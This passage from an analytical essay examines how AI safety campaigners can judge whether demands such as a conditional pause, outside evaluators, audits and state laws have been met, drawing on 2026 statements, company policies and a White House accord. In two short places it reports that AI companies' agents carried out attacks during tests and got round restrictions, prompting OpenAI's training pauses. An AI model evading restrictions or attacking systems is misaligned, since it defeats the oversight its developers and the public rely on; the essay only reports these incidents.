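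One reason for the gap is that voters rarely choose a candidate over AI alone. A Public Citizen polling memo (2026) lists a finding that 76% of voters would prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. But a real candidate also has a party and a position on taxes. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in five countries in which people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem. AI may rank higher now, but few Americans in AP-NORC's poll thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so voters worried about AI had no obvious way to vote on it.

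A Democratic primary in Michigan is a partial exception. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement, won the nomination for Congress there in August 2026, in part by appealing to fears about data centres. He has since called for a pause on both AI models and data centre construction. His win shows that fears about nearby data centres can move votes, but it doesn't show that support for a pause on AI models did.

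The clearest evidence from actual ballots also concerns data centres. In More Perfect Union's count of the 2026 local votes, 77% favoured restrictions, well above the 57% or 38% who chose a local ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Much of the difference is probably because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Some measures also fell short of a ban. A large win on an issue may not carry over to candidates who support it, as Walter Mondale found after he endorsed the nuclear freeze.

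## How can campaigners tell whether a demand has been met?

When a country lowers its speed limits, campaigners can count road deaths before and after. Leicht points out that AI safety campaigners have no such figure for the risk of human extinction from AI, because even a large fall in that risk would produce no visible change. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelt laws to car design to speed limits, and justify each move by its effect on deaths. Without an agreed measure, it is harder for AI safety campaigners to justify replacing one demand with another.

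Campaigners would learn little about whether a law worked by waiting to see if a catastrophe happens. Axios quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade above 10%. Suppose the chance is exactly 10%, and a new law would halve it to 5% if it worked. Humanity would then have a 95% chance of surviving the decade if the law worked and a 90% chance if it didn't. Someone who began with even odds that the law worked should raise their estimate only to about 51% after surviving the decade.

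Campaigners can count smaller harms. Since Leicht wrote in September 2025, AI companies have disclosed several attacks that their own agents carried out during tests, and California now requires developers to report serious incidents. But reports could rise because AI has become more dangerous or because companies have become more honest, so an incident count is a much less reliable measure of safety than a count of road deaths.

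### From a statement to less risk

Nobody can observe the risk directly, so campaigners have to judge their progress by other evidence, from what a target says to what happens in the world.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The target was willing to say it | Whether the target will act, or bind a successor |
| Company policy | The company has a written rule that outsiders can quote | Whether the company follows the rule or will rewrite it |
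| Law | Legislators have bound companies that would have refused | Whether anyone checks, and whether the law will survive |
| Enforcement | Officials know what companies are doing and act on breaches | Whether the rule covers the dangerous behaviour |
| Less risk | The demand had leverage | How much of the fall the campaign caused |

A campaign can win a law that is then poorly enforced. In 1998, after California's anti-smoking campaigners had won a ban, customers went on smoking in most freestanding bars. Even a well-enforced rule may do little. For example, inspectors could confirm that every AI company had published a safety plan without learning whether the plans made anyone safer.

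### One demand checked against the record

Stop the AI Race asks only for a statement, so the group's success should be easy to judge. Its demand is met if the chief executive of a major AI company publicly commits to pausing frontier model development, on the one condition that every other major company in the world credibly does the same. A statement of opinion would not be enough.

The group published its own assessment of the companies before its March 2026 rally. SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026) quotes the group as saying that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was "open to a conditional pause". The group also noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. Its last example was OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing if another company gets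 closer to AGI. OpenAI would then help that company finish the work, so the promise isn't a commitment to a joint pause.

Demis Hassabis replied "I think so" to a question about a collective pause, which is the closest any chief executive has come to meeting the demand. He was probably sincere, since he had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought a pause by the signatories alone would be useless, and that it would need the whole world, including China, and somebody to monitor it. But he said only that he thought he would support a pause and did not promise to carry one out, so a strict reader would say that he agreed with the demand but did not grant it.

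**Amodei.** In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
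3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but only proposed the rest. None of this meets the demand, because Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan also treats Chinese companies differently from American ones. According to Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

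By November Amodei seemed to have rejected the demand outright. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A pause that everyone joined would remove only the worry about authoritarian states. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked him to say plainly whether he would want a pause that included all relevant parties, and presumed that he would not. But the Anthropic Institute had said it expected the company to slow or pause if its rivals verifiably did, so it isn't clear what Anthropic would do.

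Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the September essay that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access, which is a real commitment but not a commitment to pause. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither his reply nor Elon Musk's, "Dario is right", fully endorsed the plan. Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Leicht had warned about this kind of apparent win. If companies keep their best models for internal use, campaigners see fewer releases, but outsiders can no longer test those models and the companies can still use them to build the next ones.

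In August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September, after more incidents in which its agents got round restrictions, it said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

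These pauses required more of OpenAI than a promise would have, but they don't meet the demand either. OpenAI stopped because of its own incidents, and it made no promise about what it would do if its rivals stopped. The scope of the September pause is unclear. If "with tool-use" applies to the whole list, training that didn't involve tools could have continued, although press reports described a pause in training the latest models.

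| Event | Public commitment? | To pause frontier development? | If rivals do the same? | Demand met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's "I think so" | No, an opinion | Yes | Yes | Only on a generous reading |
| Amodei's September essay | Yes, to evaluators | No | No | No |
| Altman's reply | Yes, to evaluators | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's pauses | Yes, to its own pause | In part | No | No |

On a strict reading nobody has met the demand, and one of its strengths is that an outsider can work this out. Observers could still disagree because the press has reported other versions of it. Futurism described the March rally as a call for "a complete stop to AI development", and even a firm promise from Hassabis would have fallen short of that. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* described a temporary international agreement under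 which companies could keep running existing models but not train larger ones. A reader of that article would check whether governments had acted and ignore the chief executives.

The wording is also ambiguous, because "does the same" could mean two things. Suppose there are five major companies and each promises to pause once the other four have *paused*. All five could keep their promises forever without anyone stopping, because none would have to pause until the other four had. A chief executive could therefore agree to this version without giving up much. If each company instead promises to pause once the other four have credibly *promised* to do so, the fifth promise would oblige all five to stop immediately. The group could remove the ambiguity by adding a date on which everyone would stop.

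In November the group demanded that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree to a treaty banning superintelligence. A protester quoted in Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* reasoned that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States did, China would. The result was easy to judge, because the two presidents met five days after the rally and produced no treaty. They did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At their September summit they had also agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Both agreements might be useful, but neither is a ban on superintelligence. If the marchers had demanded only "cooperation on AI safety", Trump could have claimed he had delivered it.

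### How companies and governments took wins back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause if the company didn't have adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The news outlet Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Campaigners who had counted the old policy as a win could see what they had lost, but they couldn't stop the change because the company was free to rewrite its own rules.

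The usual defence is that no company can slow down first without losing ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this view is widespread among AI developers. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies therefore want neutral, government-backed rules and a way to verify that a slowdown is happening. This is a reasonable argument for a collective pause, but it is also a reason for campaigners not to rely on a company's promise to stop by itself. The promise would matter most when the race was closest, which is when the company would have the strongest reason to break it.

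People already disagree about whether companies have kept their promise to give evaluators access. In November, Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. In December, Mowshowitz wrote that the companies were letting evaluators in but without the full "employee-like access" they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Both statements could be true. Many employees can't see everything either, so a company can restrict an evaluator heavily and still call the access employee-like.

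According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's SB 53, in addition to its existing safety policy. A campaigner checking whether Anthropic follows its legal plan would therefore not be checking the policy that the company says guides its decisions.

Progress on the demand for testing before release has been uneven for longer. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would make sure their products were safe before release. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Fifteen companies had joined by the end of that year. President Biden then built on the pledges with an executive order, and Apple became the sixteenth company to join (White House, 2024).

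Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed a new order, which PPC Land (2026) describes as bringing back the safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier. But the new review is voluntary. The Next Web reports that companies may submit a model to the government 30 days before release, whereas an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. A campaigner who wanted government testing could have claimed some success in 2023, but would have lost it in 2025 and regained only a weaker version in 2026.

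The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies whose executives signed. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Each of the six companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee it all.

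Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The companies can therefore choose their own auditors, nearly the same gap O'Brien and Miller noticed in the pledges three years earlier. An outsider could check whether a company had named an auditor and a board committee, but could learn what the auditor found only if the company published it.

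The accord partly meets the demand for independent audits but does not meet the demand for a pause. Three days before the signing, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Like the loosened freeze resolution of 1983, the accord let people with opposite aims sign the same text. Amodei wants limits on the pace of AI, while Trump could support a document in which the companies police themselves.

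### What campaigners can count

Campaigners can count the laws that pass. The transparency laws in California and New York are solid wins, because they bind companies whether or not their chief executives agree. But a bill can be weakened before it passes, as New York's was, and a count of laws doesn't show this.

A Senate vote gives an even clearer number. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to impose a multi-year ban on state AI regulation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Campaigners against it had a single target and a single decision, and the result was public. Leicht counts the vote as one of the field's few political victories of the period, and says public opposition reached senators through figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn.

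The size of the majority overstates the support for removing the provision. Ted Cruz, its leading advocate in the Senate, was among the 99 who voted to remove it, but he did so once defeat was clear. The vote only protected the states' power to pass laws and didn't require any company to do anything. The question of a federal override of state AI laws has since returned. Amodei's November essay treats it as a hotly debated issue, and Mowshowitz discusses new proposals that would at least offer some federal rules in exchange.

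ControlAI counts supporters instead of votes. More than 100 British politicians have publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The list is useful because constituents can hold each person on it to a stated position. But it combines members of the House of Commons with members of the House of Lords and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Even if the first hundred all sat in the Commons, they would fill only about 15% of its 650 seats. The list shows that the position has become respectable, but that support is far short of the votes needed to pass a law.

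Politicians may also agree without being ready to act. In February 2026 a member of the European Parliament told campaigners in Brussels that she shared their position but needed more public support. A tally of supporters would include her even if she took no action. A more informative count would separate politicians who had signed a statement from those who had asked a question in parliament, sponsored a bill or voted for one.

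### Do small wins build towards larger ones?

Many campaigners expect small wins to add up, as PauseAI did when it asked chief executives for public statements of support. The best precedent is the ban on smoking in bars, which began with town ordinances and spread to states and then countries.

Some events in 2026 fit this view. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September, and Altman promised to match them almost immediately. Seventeen days after the essay, six companies signed an accord that called for outside auditors, though OpenAI's accidents over the summer had probably made all of them more willing to agree. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators in an outline for a federal law, along with risk assessments, audits, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and a pacing requirement. He cited the accord as a step in the same direction. The accord's text,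 quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The federal testing rules are evidence against the view that voluntary pledges lead to lasting regulation. The 2023 pledges did lead to Biden's stronger executive order, but Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Congress had not put the rules into law, which would have made them harder to undo.

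Small wins can also persuade supporters that the problem is under control. This happened to the movement against nuclear testing after 1963, when the superpowers moved their tests underground. Something similar may have begun with AI. Stop the AI Race drew about 400 people to its San Francisco march in July, according to Financial Express, and about 150 to its rally there in November, after the accord. But the evidence is weak, because Hindustan Times put the July crowd at just over 200, so the fall may have been small. The November rally may also have drawn fewer people because it was one of about twenty events around the world and its targets were in Washington and Beijing rather than nearby.

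If Leicht is right that small demands don't mobilise many people, such demands fail to create public pressure rather than use it up. The Senate vote is a partial counterexample, because many people mobilised over a narrow question about state powers. But they were opposing a change, and it is often easier to rouse people against a change than in favour of one.

It also matters who grants the small win. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) welcomes Amodei's criticism of the race but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf points out that Amodei called for a slower pace when his own company was winning and preparing to go public. Each safeguard that companies adopt voluntarily gives legislators a reason to wait and see how it works. Amodei answers that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and he wants a federal law that lets states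 go further.

The small wins most likely to lead to larger measures are probably those that produce something the larger measures would need. A collective pause, for example, would require a way to verify that companies had stopped, and evaluators already working inside the companies could help provide it. A chief executive's statement of concern would not. On this view, campaigners could treat the accord as unfinished and ask each signatory to name its auditor and publish the auditor's findings by a fixed date. A refusal would be public and specific, while agreement would give campaigners better evidence for their next demand.
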